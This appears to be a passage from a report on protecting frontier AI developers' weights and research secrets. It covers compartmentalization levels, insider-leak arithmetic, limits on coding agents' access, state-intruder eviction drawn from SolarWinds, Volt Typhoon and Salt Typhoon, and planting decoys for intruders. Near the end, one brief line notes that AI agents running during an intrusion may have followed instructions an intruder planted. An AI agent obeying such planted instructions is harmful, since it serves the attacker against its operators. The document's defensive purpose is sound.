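Permissions should also expire. Otherwise, employees collect them as they change teams, and an intruder who takes over a long-serving employee's account gets all of them. An administrator might get access for one afternoon to fix a fault, after which the system withdraws it. At higher security levels, working copies of sensitive files become unreadable when a project ends.

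### RAND's five insight security levels

RAND's 2026 report turns these measures into five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same attackers as its levels for weights. A developer may reasonably choose different levels for its weights and its research secrets. For example, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2 if it thinks a rival is more likely to target the weights.

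The main difference between the levels is compartmentalization, which begins at ISL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented company where one team has a secret recipe for training models with much less compute. Dr Chen, on another team, is deciding which training data to collect next and needs to know how the amount of compute the recipe saves depends on the data.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her team's systems can reach |
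|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the full recipe | The recipe and other teams' secrets |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary | Her team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | A researcher on the other team prepares a summary, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams | The same, but requests to many teams would attract attention |
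| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy to her |
| ISL5 | An administrative office forwards her request, and the summary arrives on removable media under a two-person rule | The same, with no network route to the other team |

ISL2 depends largely on managers sharing less. At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword that doesn't describe its contents, and staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter. Software enforces the access lists and updates every connected system when someone joins or leaves.

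At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder with full control of one team's servers can't read another team's files. The operating system also tracks copies and extracts of a sensitive file and blocks attempts to save them in unapproved places. Independent testers try to cross each boundary.

Under ISL5, staff on the most sensitive projects belong to one compartment at a time and may have to wait before joining another. They can't work on secrets from home, and the company might require them to live on or near the site. Compartments buy equipment from different suppliers, so that one tampered product doesn't expose them all.

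RAND expects most companies could reach ISL3 without changing beyond recognition, but it designed that level to stop criminal groups and insiders, not leading state agencies. The important change against a state comes at ISL4, where an employee planted by an intelligence service should be able to reach only one compartment. These are expert judgements about what each level should achieve, and RAND did not test them against real intruders.

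### The SL5 standard for AI data centres

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a developer could protect its systems from the most capable states. It is a first draft from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from AI companies, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special chips. By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

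Under the draft, the developer builds a network with no outside connections and puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves" inside it. The developer does all training, running and studying of the protected models in these enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site and accepts only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't write and run code there as they go. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest of five staff clearance levels. A hardware limit on outbound data is meant to keep the weights in even if nobody notices an attempted theft.

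The draft also applies two-person control to the secure areas, where two authorized people must be present at all times. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter unescorted. The developer repeats background checks every 18 months at the lowest clearance level and every 13 months at the highest.

The strictest of these controls protect the weights. Staff still do research on the wider network, where they can try out new code more freely, so an intruder or insider there could collect techniques and experimental results. A developer would need something like RAND's compartments on that network too. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, and warn that the rules on enclaves might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

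### How much division reduces the loss

Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff and each has a 0.5% chance of working for a rival, the rate Dean assumed for privileged employees. At least one of them then almost certainly works for the rival, so if all staff can see everything, the rival will almost certainly get all the secrets.

Now suppose the developer divides its staff into 20 groups of 50, and each group holds a twentieth of the secrets. The company still almost certainly has an insider. But the chance that a particular group has one is

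1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%

so the rival can expect to get about 22% of the secrets. On average there are five insiders, who could expose five groups at most, or 25% of the secrets. The figure is slightly lower because two of them sometimes belong to the same group.

The expected share of secrets exposed depends on how many people can see each one. If *m* people can, the share is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, the same formula used earlier for insiders.

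| Arrangement | People who can see each secret | Expected share exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | 1,000 | over 99% |
| 5 groups of 200 | 200 | 63% |
| 20 groups of 50 | 50 | 22% |
| 20 groups, plus 10 managers who see everything | 60 | 26% |
| 20 groups, with everyone keeping access to two former groups | 150 | 53% |
| 100 groups of 10 | 10 | 5% |

The ten managers add only four percentage points to the expected loss, but they raise the chance of a total loss from close to zero to 5%, because a single manager who is an insider could hand over everything. Without the managers, a total loss would require an insider in all 20 groups. Old permissions have a larger effect on the expected loss, which more than doubles if everyone has changed groups twice and kept their earlier access.

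The example assumes that staff are compromised independently, that each insider passes on everything their group knows and nothing else, and that all groups' secrets are equally valuable. A capable rival would target the groups with the most valuable secrets. If five groups held half the total value, a rival with one insider in each would get that half.

A twentieth of a developer's secrets may be worth less than a twentieth of the value of them all. For example, a method for cleaning data may help little without the training recipe it was meant for. But a rival can combine fragments from several sources, as Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, feared an enemy spy network would do.

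For a network intruder, *m* counts accounts instead of people, and independence is a less realistic assumption. An intruder who takes over an account with administrator rights in all 20 groups gets past every boundary at once. For this reason, under ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys.

The division also preserves more of the developer's lead. In the lag calculation, a full flow of secrets cut the rival's normal lag from 7 months to 5. If the effect is proportional to the share of secrets the rival sees, seeing 22% of them would cut the lag only to 6.4 months.

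### Project limits at OpenAI and access for coding agents

OpenAI tightened access to its research and vetted staff more thoroughly in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarised a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. The company reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released its competing model that January.

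The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a system called "information tenting", in which employees can open only the projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, staff with access could discuss it only with each other. The company also keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves an internet connection. These measures resemble parts of ISL3, though the published accounts don't show how many people have access to each tent or how many managers have access to all of them.

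AI coding agents make such limits harder to maintain. An agent often works better when it can read more of the company's code, so the company has a reason to give it wide access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants could show employees material from compartments they aren't allowed to enter.

In the 20-group example, an agent that can read everything and will answer anyone's questions raises the expected loss back above 99%. Even if the agent gives any insider only a tenth of the secrets held by other groups, the expected loss rises from 22% to about 30%.

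A developer can avoid this by giving each agent only the permissions of the person using it. That is harder when one agent works for several teams, or runs for days and passes tasks to other agents. The developer then has to decide what each agent may read for each task, and remove the permission afterwards. Limiting which files an agent can open also won't help if the developer trained the underlying model on every team's documents.

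RAND's ISL4 bans coding assistants that send data to outside suppliers. A frontier developer can comply fairly easily by using its own models, but that doesn't keep one team's secrets from another. Thiergart and colleagues propose running AI-written experiments with limited privileges in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. They also suggest that a protected model could output only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out.

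*AI Security Priorities* reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked better permission systems for AI agents third in importance among the measures they considered. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from such recommendations. Still, an agent with access to everything is a clear risk, because any employee who can question it could obtain information they aren't permitted to see.

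### The Manhattan Project and Klaus Fuchs

During the American effort to build an atomic bomb, General Leslie Groves let workers learn only what they needed for their own jobs, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes a system of coloured badges. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while senior scientists wore white ones, which at Los Alamos admitted them to lectures on the whole project's progress.

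The lectures were an exception to Groves's rule. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted that its scientists needed weekly talks to solve difficult problems. One of those scientists was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team and was spying for the Soviet Union. He worked in the Theoretical Physics Division under Hans Bethe, who called him "one of the most valuable men in my division" (National Park Service, *Manhattan Project Scientists Klaus Fuchs*).

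The FBI interviewed Fuchs's former colleagues in 1950. Bethe said that Fuchs knew as much restricted information as anyone and hardly needed to ask questions. Another physicist, George Placzek, thought Fuchs could have supplied valuable information from memory, without stealing any documents. When Fuchs had no copy of a document, he wrote out the equations and data from memory before meeting his Soviet contact, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*.

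Fuchs had also worked in two separate parts of the project. Before Los Alamos, he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. ISL5's limits on moving between compartments would have made his move to Los Alamos harder, but he would still have learned the bomb's design if he had worked only there.

British security officers had one day to review Fuchs's case before he joined the project, according to the Nuclear Museum. A developer that divides access should focus most of its vetting on the few people who can cross the boundaries, because dividing access doesn't protect against them.

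Strictly dividing the work probably limited what most of the project's workers could reveal, although nobody can count leaks that didn't happen. Fuchs's case shows how much the risk of making an exception depends on who it covers. It also shows why Oppenheimer wanted one. He told the FBI that a paper by Fuchs had once made the project's leaders realise they were approaching a problem from the wrong angle. If Los Alamos had confined Fuchs to a narrow task, he would have had less to betray, but the laboratory might have missed that correction.

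### The cost in research speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that the United States should accept slower research in return for better security. A 10% slowdown might hurt one company in competition with others, but he thought the country would be better off if every company accepted it, because a lead that grows at 90% of the usual speed is better than losing the whole lead to theft.

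The comparison overstates the benefit of security. A rival that reads every secret still needs time and chips to use them, so it doesn't eliminate the lead. And no realistic division of access stops every leak. A fairer comparison is between the 5-month lag when the rival gets every secret and the 6.4-month lag when it gets 22% of them.

In the catch-up equation, the developer's lead in capability settles at its pace divided by *k*, the rate at which the rival catches up. If dividing access slows the developer by 10%, its lead is 0.9 × 6.4, or about 5.8 months of progress at the original pace, which is still more than the 5 months it would have without divided access. On these assumptions, dividing access increases the lead as long as it slows research by less than about 22%.

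A slowdown is harder to justify if the rival can make more progress on its own. For a rival that can manage half the developer's original pace unaided, the largest worthwhile slowdown falls to about 11%, so one of 10% would barely be worthwhile. These figures depend on the assumed value of stolen secrets, but they suggest that Aschenbrenner's 10% is acceptable and that a developer could easily lose more from severe restrictions than from the leaks they prevent.

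Nobody has published a measurement of how much compartmentalization slows AI research, but OpenAI has given some idea of how much research time sudden security changes can take. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, it said it had paused AI training for two weeks and announced new security rules (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and some research projects stayed on hold for longer. Aschenbrenner had warned that companies would lose more time if they put off security and then had to introduce it all at once.

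RAND's experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that the stricter measures would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense, which depends on the particular secret as well as on the company.

Another objection is that leaks don't matter much if American companies can stay ahead by working faster. Aschenbrenner replied that China might be able to build larger data centres more quickly, and that a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make very powerful AI safe. China's shortage of advanced chips weakens the first point for now. The second is stronger, but everyone would benefit from a longer lead, while a company that slowed down when its American competitors didn't would be the only one to lose ground. Each company therefore has less reason to act without a common rule.

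A developer can limit how much compartmentalization slows research by applying it only to its most valuable secrets. Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea. If 30 people know those details, the chance that at least one is an insider is 14% at Dean's rate. The rest of the staff can keep sharing ordinary research with little loss of speed.

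## Removing a state intruder from a network

A developer that finds an intruder has to close every way back in, because closing only one may just warn the intruder. Three campaigns show why this is hard.

Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network monitoring product from the American company SolarWinds. SolarWinds released the updates between March and June 2020, according to HealthITSecurity's *DHS CISA Shares Remediation, Risk Guidance for SolarWinds Compromise*, and customers installed them as usual. By the time the campaign was discovered that December, the hackers could get into some of the networks without using Orion.

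Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, uses its victims' own administrative tools and accounts, which leaves little malware to find. In the advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, US agencies reported signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). Much of the equipment is hard to inspect or replace, and officials have contradicted each other about whether the hackers are gone.

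The SVR was spying on governments and companies, and Salt Typhoon wanted phone records and intelligence on officials. Volt Typhoon appeared to be preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, US officials said in a statement published by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024). None of these campaigns was mainly about stealing research. A group preparing for disruption can leave a foothold untouched for years, while a rival that wants each new AI model has to keep coming back.

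The most detailed official procedure is CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*. CISA published it in May 2021, five months after the compromise was discovered, for federal agencies whose networks the hackers had explored. It has three phases (preparation, eviction and follow-up), and CISA told agencies to complete the eviction steps fully and in order.

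### Establishing how far the intruder has got

Investigators start with the machines they know were compromised. They list every password or key that each machine held and every system those credentials opened, then repeat the process for those systems. The list grows quickly. If one machine held three administrators' passwords and each opened 20 other machines, there are 60 more machines to check. If each of those held three more passwords, there are 180 more passwords to trace.

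If an agency couldn't confirm that all activity by the credentials on its Orion server was harmless, CISA required it to assume that the hackers held the most powerful of those credentials. This assumption makes the clean-up larger, but wrongly assuming that they are safe can leave the hackers in control of the whole network.

Volt Typhoon's use of real administrators' accounts makes it even harder to determine how far an intrusion has spread. Investigators have to look for behaviour that is unusual for a given account, such as a login to a server its owner has never used. CISA noted that this is often the only way to find such activity. But a developer with one year of logs can trace only one year of access, and should assume that before then the intruder had reached anything the same credentials could open.

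The visits may also be short. Researchers at Lumen, a telecommunications company, found that Volt Typhoon's sessions averaged roughly four hours (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*). The hackers then removed traces of their activity. At 10 megabits a second, an intruder could take about 18 gigabytes in four hours. That is enough for a large collection of code and documents, but taking a 2-terabyte model would require about 111 such visits. A developer that finds signs of a few short sessions should therefore worry more about its research secrets than its weights, unless the intruder had a much faster connection.

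Two teams searching separately can estimate how many compromised machines they have missed. Suppose the first finds 12, the second finds 10, and eight of these are the same. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's machines. If it found the same share of all compromised machines, there are 15 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same machines, such as routers that send no logs. If new machines keep turning up late in the search, the developer isn't ready to start removing the intruder.

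### Preserving evidence

Many of the later steps destroy evidence of how the intruder got in and what it took. Restarting a machine wipes its memory, and rebuilding it wipes the disk. CISA's guidance has no separate step for preserving evidence, so a developer has to add one before the eviction begins.

Saving evidence takes time, and the intruder may still be active. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise* records that in December 2020 the agency ordered other agencies to disconnect or power down Orion immediately, but those with the necessary skills had to copy the affected servers' memory or disks first. An AI developer should be able to make such copies, but not of every machine in a large data centre. It can start with the login servers, the devices at the edge of the network and the machines that can reach model weights.

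Records of outbound traffic are especially important to an AI developer because they may show whether the intruder copied a model out of the network. The developer should move these and its login records to storage that the intruder can't reach. If the developer finishes the clean-up and still can't tell how the intruder got in or which models the intruder copied, it preserved too little evidence. It then has to plan for the worst case, and may leave the original entry point open.

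### Cutting every route at once

CISA's first eviction step was to disconnect the whole network from the internet. CISA expected agencies to stay offline for three to five days. An agency could disconnect only part of its network if it could confidently identify every compromised system and account, but CISA warned that stolen credentials make this difficult.

Blocking the addresses an intruder connects from is much less effective. Volt Typhoon reaches its targets through chains of hacked routers and other devices, a method Lumen's researchers call Silent Train. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) reports that the hackers use each chain for one entry, then discard it, and can build another in under two minutes. They relied on this method more heavily after the US government disrupted one of their older networks of hacked devices in early 2024. A defender therefore has to cut the connection at its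 own end.

In 2024, after months of searching for suspicious activity, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system in a data centre to expel Chinese hackers, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The company had found the intrusion early and largely avoided a wider breach. Cutting one cable would not have been enough if the hackers had already spread to other systems.

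The developer also has to decide how long to investigate before it removes the intruder. Suppose the intruder has three routes in, and the developer has a 60% chance of having found each one. The chance of having found all three is 0.6³, or 22%. If another month's work raises the chance for each route to 90%, the chance of finding all three rises to 73%.

An intruder who survives a failed eviction would stay another 8.7 months on average, if the median time to detection is six months and the chance of discovery is the same every month. The intruder would therefore keep access for an average of about 6.8 more months if the developer acts at once, compared with 3.3 if it waits a month first, including that month.

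Those figures apply only if the intruder doesn't notice the investigation. Responders should plan on separate devices and avoid the company's email and chat, which the intruder may be reading. If the intruder has begun copying weights, the developer should immediately cut the connection it is using and accept a greater risk of missing another route. Some defenders deliberately leave an intruder in place to mislead it, but that requires much closer control over what it can reach.

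If a supposedly clean machine tries to contact an unfamiliar outside address once the network is offline, this shows that the search missed something. The absence of such attempts is weaker evidence that the network is clean, because the intruder's program may be dormant.

Legal orders can leave physical connections in place too. American regulators denied or revoked the licences of three Chinese state-owned carriers between 2019 and 2022 but never required them to remove equipment or cut private network links. A House committee found that the remaining equipment and links may have helped keep the hackers' infrastructure running, according to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks*.

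### Replacing credentials and signing keys

In the SolarWinds campaign, removing the Orion software didn't always remove the hackers. Once inside, they targeted the systems that control who can log in. Many companies have one login server that confirms employees' identities to outside services, such as Microsoft's cloud. The server signs a short electronic statement identifying the employee, and the service accepts anyone who presents a correctly signed one.

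A thief who steals the key that signs a company's login statements can forge these statements for any employee. The thief doesn't need the employee's password or security key, so changing them doesn't keep the thief out. The company has to replace the signing key. One sign that it hasn't is a login to the cloud service with no matching entry on the company's own login server, because a forged statement never passes through that server.

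Windows networks have a similar weakness. A central server gives each user a ticket protected by a secret key, and an intruder with the key can make tickets for any account. CISA told agencies to change this key twice, waiting for the first change to finish before starting the second. Windows keeps the previous key as well as the current one, so a single change leaves the stolen key usable.

The company then has to replace almost everything else that proves identity: passwords for staff and automated accounts, the keys for network devices, and the secrets behind login codes. Every replacement can break something, but after months of hidden access the company can't know everything the intruder stole, so it can't limit the replacements to known thefts. *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers linked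 malware that steals keys from Cisco network-management software to infrastructure overlapping Silent Train. Network devices therefore need new keys as well as repaired software.

The order of these steps matters because an intruder who is still connected can steal the new credentials. CISA had agencies disconnect their networks first. It also told them to secure powerful accounts in Microsoft's cloud before cancelling existing login sessions, since an intruder who still controls an administrator's account can log in again. After changing the credentials for network devices, the company should watch for failed logins. Some will come from forgotten programs still using an old password, but others may come from the intruder.

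### Rebuilding systems that can't be trusted

CISA told agencies to wipe an ordinary computer and reinstall its software from a clean copy if the intruder had changed it, but said this might not be necessary if the intruder had only read data on it. That exception is risky for the most valuable systems, because an intruder who hides well leaves no sign of its changes. I would rebuild every machine that can reach model weights or issue credentials, even if it looks untouched.

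For network devices, CISA recommended reinstalling known-good software and comparing what was running with the manufacturer's version. It also told agencies to check devices' startup settings, since a malicious setting there can return after a restart. BRICKSTORM returned after one victim's clean-up, which shows why a single successful scan isn't enough.

Telephone companies have a much harder job. They grew by buying other companies, and each purchase brought equipment with its own flaws. In CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows*, Laura Galante, a former US intelligence official, described networks "layered with everything from copper wires" to the newest mobile technology. Removing an intruder from even one carrier would probably mean examining tens of thousands of computers and devices. Many ordinary security tools work poorly on mobile networks, and a carrier can't switch off its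 phone service for five days while it rebuilds.

Carriers have therefore had to clean equipment while it is running, and many of the openings remain. A survey of four types of network device that Salt Typhoon is known or thought to have exploited found more than 200,000 reachable from the internet, most of them in the United States. The number had fallen by only 25% in the six months from October 2024. Not all were necessarily vulnerable, but an evicted group still has many places to try again. If a rebuilt device is infected again, the carrier has probably missed a stolen credential or another compromised machine nearby.

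### Watching for return

The Salt Typhoon case shows how hard it is to verify that an eviction worked. In December 2024, US officials confirmed that the hackers still had access and said they didn't yet know the full scope of the hack, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). A letter from Maria Cantwell of the Senate Commerce Committee quotes the officials as calling it "impossible" to predict when the hackers would be fully out. AT&T and Verizon issued reassuring statements the same month.

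In May 2025 the FBI was still waiting for a sign that the Salt Typhoon hackers were fully removed from telecom firms (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms*, 2025). In another interview that year, the FBI's Brett Leatherman called them "largely contained" and "dormant" (CyberScoop, *Top FBI cyber official*). He said they were locked into their current positions and weren't taking information.

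In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner told reporters, "I believe they're still inside," but said intelligence agencies had given him conflicting assessments (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government*, 2025). Two months later another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, called the threat "still very, very much ongoing" (CyberScoop, *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are 'still very much ongoing'*, 2026).

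These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different questions. A dormant intruder may take nothing and still have access, which would count as persistent compromise. Machtinger was describing the group's threat in general, and a group can still threaten a company that has expelled it. Warner was the most direct about whether the hackers remained, but he relied on other people's assessments.

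The evidence that might settle the question isn't public. Cantwell wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that AT&T and Verizon had refused to supply documents supporting their claims to be secure. She said in Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026) that the carriers had blocked the release of the security firm Mandiant's assessments of their networks. In November 2026 Gallagher reported that the government agency CISA had also withheld a 2022 report on "major structural vulnerabilities" in telephone networks for four years.

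As of late 2026, nobody has publicly shown that the carriers' networks are clear of the intruders. Federal officials still warn about the group, and a Senate bill introduced in September would set voluntary security standards in response, according to Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*. The industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos has similarly warned that many of Volt Typhoon's intrusions may never be discovered, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*.

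In the earlier example, an eviction after a month's investigation had a 27% chance of missing at least one route. The table gives estimates of how far that chance falls if the developer then sees no sign of the intruder, depending on how quickly its monitoring would normally detect an intruder.

| Quiet time since eviction | Median detection time 6 months | Median detection time 2 months |
|---|---|---|
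| None | 27% | 27% |
| 2 months | 23% | 16% |
| 6 months | 16% | 4% |
| 1 year | 9% | under 1% |

Two months without signs of an intruder are weak evidence of removal under ordinary monitoring but much stronger evidence under better monitoring, so a developer should install better monitoring before reconnecting. The table covers only an intruder who never left. A rival can also break in again from outside, and it has good reason to try after losing valuable access.

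### Evicting an intruder from an AI developer

CISA wrote its guidance for office networks, so an AI developer has to adapt it to data centres with thousands of machines. The developer has one advantage over a telephone company in that the servers in a training cluster are often nearly identical, so it can install the same verified software on all of them. Rebuilding 10,000 servers in batches of 500, at three hours per batch, would take two and a half days.

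Reinstalling a server's main software may not remove the intruder. Servers also contain small management computers that work below the operating system, and an intruder who changed the software on one of these could survive the rebuild. The developer should check that software too, and keep rebuilt servers apart from those not yet rebuilt, because an intruder on an old server may infect a rebuilt one.

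Training jobs are relatively easy to interrupt because the developer can resume from the latest checkpoint. The main cost is idle equipment. If a cluster has 100,000 chips and each costs $2 an hour, three to five days offline wastes $14 million to $24 million of computing time. OpenAI paused training for longer than that, two weeks, in August 2026.

The alternative is to cut the cluster's outside connections and let the run continue. This saves time and is reasonable if investigators are confident that the intruder never reached the cluster. If the intruder did reach it, they may have changed the training code, and the developer could spend weeks training a model it can't trust. Checkpoints also need inspection, because some file formats can run hidden code when a program opens them, and restoring an infected checkpoint could undo the eviction.

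Service to customers is harder to stop. For eviction, CISA treats all machines that trust each other or share account credentials with the affected systems as one network. If a developer's customer-facing servers share administrator accounts with its research systems, it may have to take both offline. A developer that has already separated them can take its research network offline for a week with little effect on customers.

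**Cloud suppliers** control some of the evidence and clean-up. A developer that rents servers can rebuild its own software on them but can't inspect everything underneath. It needs the supplier to preserve logs, check the hardware and cancel old keys at the agreed time. Developers should settle these duties in their contracts, because several suppliers may have to act on the same day. An intruder may also get in through a supplier. According to Zetter, Volt Typhoon has targeted companies that manage other firms' computers, presumably for their access to customers' networks.

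Automated accounts may cause the most trouble. Training jobs, software tests and AI agents use keys to reach code and data, often without a person present. If a developer has 50,000 such keys and its clean-up misses one in a thousand, 50 still work. An engineer may also restore an old key to restart a stopped job, and unknowingly let the intruder back in.

The safest method is to stop all automated work, cancel every key and issue new ones only to jobs that their owners can explain. New keys should expire within hours or days. Agents should restart from clean instructions and files, since an agent that ran during the intrusion may have saved an old key or followed instructions the intruder planted. The developer can then test a sample of the cancelled keys, and if any still work, the removal isn't complete.

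Few developers will have staff who have removed a state intruder. CISA advised leaders without that experience to hire outside specialists. A developer should choose them in advance and practise the removal on a small cluster to learn which jobs fail and how long a rebuild takes.

### What the intruder keeps

A developer cannot cancel a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen password. If a rival has been copying each new model, a successful eviction reduces its persistent compromise to a one-off theft. The rival keeps the last copy it took, but that copy becomes less useful as the developer builds newer models. The rival also keeps whatever research it has read, which may help it for longer.

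The best deadline for evicting the intruder is therefore when the next important model is finished. In the lag calculation, each further stolen copy saved about 10.5 lag-months for a rival that never improved its copies. A developer that needs six weeks to investigate but will finish a model in three weeks can delay the training run. It can also move the run to newly built systems with new accounts, if it can do so without alerting the intruder.

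Knowing which model was copied last also lets the developer test what the rival could now do with it, and warn the government if the risk is serious. The developer should also assume that the rival has read its network plans and source code. Lumen's researchers saw Volt Typhoon take documents on how networks were organised, as well as credentials for long-term access. The developer can replace the credentials in days, but unless it also changes the layout of its network, the rival will already know that layout when it next tries to break in.

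## Feeding false information to a discovered intruder

A developer that finds an intruder can evict it at once, watch it, or leave false material for it to steal. Eviction stops the losses soonest. Watching shows what the intruder wants and which routes it uses, and false material might set back a rival's research. But watching and deception work only while the intruder thinks nobody has noticed, and it may keep stealing real secrets meanwhile.

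### Clifford Stoll's planted files

In August 1986, an accounting error led staff at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California to an intruder who had taken control of one of its computers. Stoll (1988) explains in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that the laboratory let him stay because he was using its computer to reach military computers and the staff wanted to find out who he was. They attached printers to the incoming lines, where he couldn't detect them, and recorded almost everything he typed. Because he read their email, they discussed him by telephone and wrote a few false messages to make him feel safe.

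The intruder rarely stayed connected for more than a few minutes, so telephone technicians could trace him only as far as a German city. Stoll's team therefore invented a set of files about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, and attached an alarm to them. The intruder found the files and spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to finish the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a fictitious secretary named in the files, asking for classified information. In 1990, a German court convicted the intruder of spying for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

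The false files only had to hold the intruder's attention for an hour. He didn't have to act on them, so they didn't need to be nearly as convincing as false research would.

Other organisations suffered much of the harm from letting the intruder continue while Stoll's team watched. Over ten months he attacked about 450 computers and got into more than 30, while the laboratory itself had no classified research to lose. The team limited the harm by warning the managers of threatened sites and by adding noise to the line when he seemed to be downloading sensitive files. Stoll also doubted that closing the way in would have removed the intruder, because the intruder had once created an account and left it untouched for six months. An AI developer has more reason to remove an intruder quickly, because its own secrets are at risk.

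### The Farewell case

The best-known case of feeding false technology to a thief began with Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet engineer who evaluated the Western technology that the KGB collected. He photographed 4,000 documents for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, and in July 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him. The documents identified more than 200 KGB officers who were collecting technology in the West. They also showed what the KGB had obtained and what it still wanted.

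Gus Weiss, a White House official, saw that the second list could be used against the KGB. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) describes how he proposed the idea to William Casey, the CIA's director, in January 1982. The CIA would supply items on the list after altering them to look genuine on arrival but fail later. By Weiss's account, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

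The United States also warned its allies, and about 200 Soviet officers and sources were expelled or exposed. Weiss credits this with the collapse of the KGB's technology collection in Europe. The expulsions are easier to confirm than the rest of the story because some governments acted openly, as France did when it expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983.

The effect of the false material is less certain. Weiss had proposed the scheme, so he wasn't a neutral judge of it. He wrote that the Soviets never detected it, but Soviet authorities arrested Vetrov at about the time of the meeting with Casey, and the CIA lost its best source on what the KGB believed. Weiss also cited a Soviet scientist's estimate that the country was 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics, but the CIA had forecast a lag of about that length before the deception began.

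The claim that the operation blew up a pipeline has much weaker support. Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion. A column by his former colleague William Safire, printed in the Taipei Times (2004) eight years after Weiss's article, described CIA sabotage that caused "a huge explosion in Siberia". Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, told a similar story in a memoir that year and dated the explosion to 1982. A KGB veteran denied it, and a 1982 explosion would have left only months to alter the equipment, pass it to the KGB and get it installed. Weiss may have had to leave secrets out of an article for a CIA journal, so the omission doesn't disprove the story, but nobody has published independent evidence for it.

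### Operation Shocker

False leads can also help a rival. Starting in 1959, the FBI had US Army sergeant Joseph Cassidy pose as a traitor for more than two decades. According to Kirkus Reviews, a secret Pentagon committee weighed every true and false item before he passed it on, and the questions Soviet agents asked him revealed gaps in their knowledge. Publishers Weekly's review of *Cassidy's Run* credits the operation with exposing ten spies, though two FBI agents died.

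Some of the material concerned a nerve gas called GJ, which American scientists had failed to turn into a usable weapon. The United States gave the Soviets the formula, hoping they would waste money on it. According to a book review reproduced in Extreme Juxtaposition's *Operation Shocker (nonfiction)*, some people thought the plan had worked, while others suspected that the leak had helped Soviet scientists develop Novichok, which one of those scientists called eight to ten times more toxic than any American nerve gas. The reviewer thought the book's author, David Wise, leaned towards the second view, but no public Soviet record settles the question.

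Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever" in another deception, in which a Soviet general working for the Americans gave Moscow false information about an American biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme in the 1970s, though it may have had other reasons.

American chemists had failed to make GJ work, but they did not know whether others could. An AI developer that presents an abandoned technique as a success takes the same risk, because a rival with different equipment or better luck might make it work. False news of a breakthrough could also persuade a rival government to spend more on AI.

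### Decoys, marks and degraded answers

The simplest tool today is a decoy, such as a file or password that nobody needs for their work. Anyone who uses it sets off an alarm. If five of the 100 most tempting files on a server are decoys and an intruder opens 20 of them at random, the chance of opening at least one decoy is 68%. Decoys can therefore expose an intruder who reads research without ever making a large transfer. They can also catch insiders, although a curious employee or an AI agent that indexes every file may cause false alarms.

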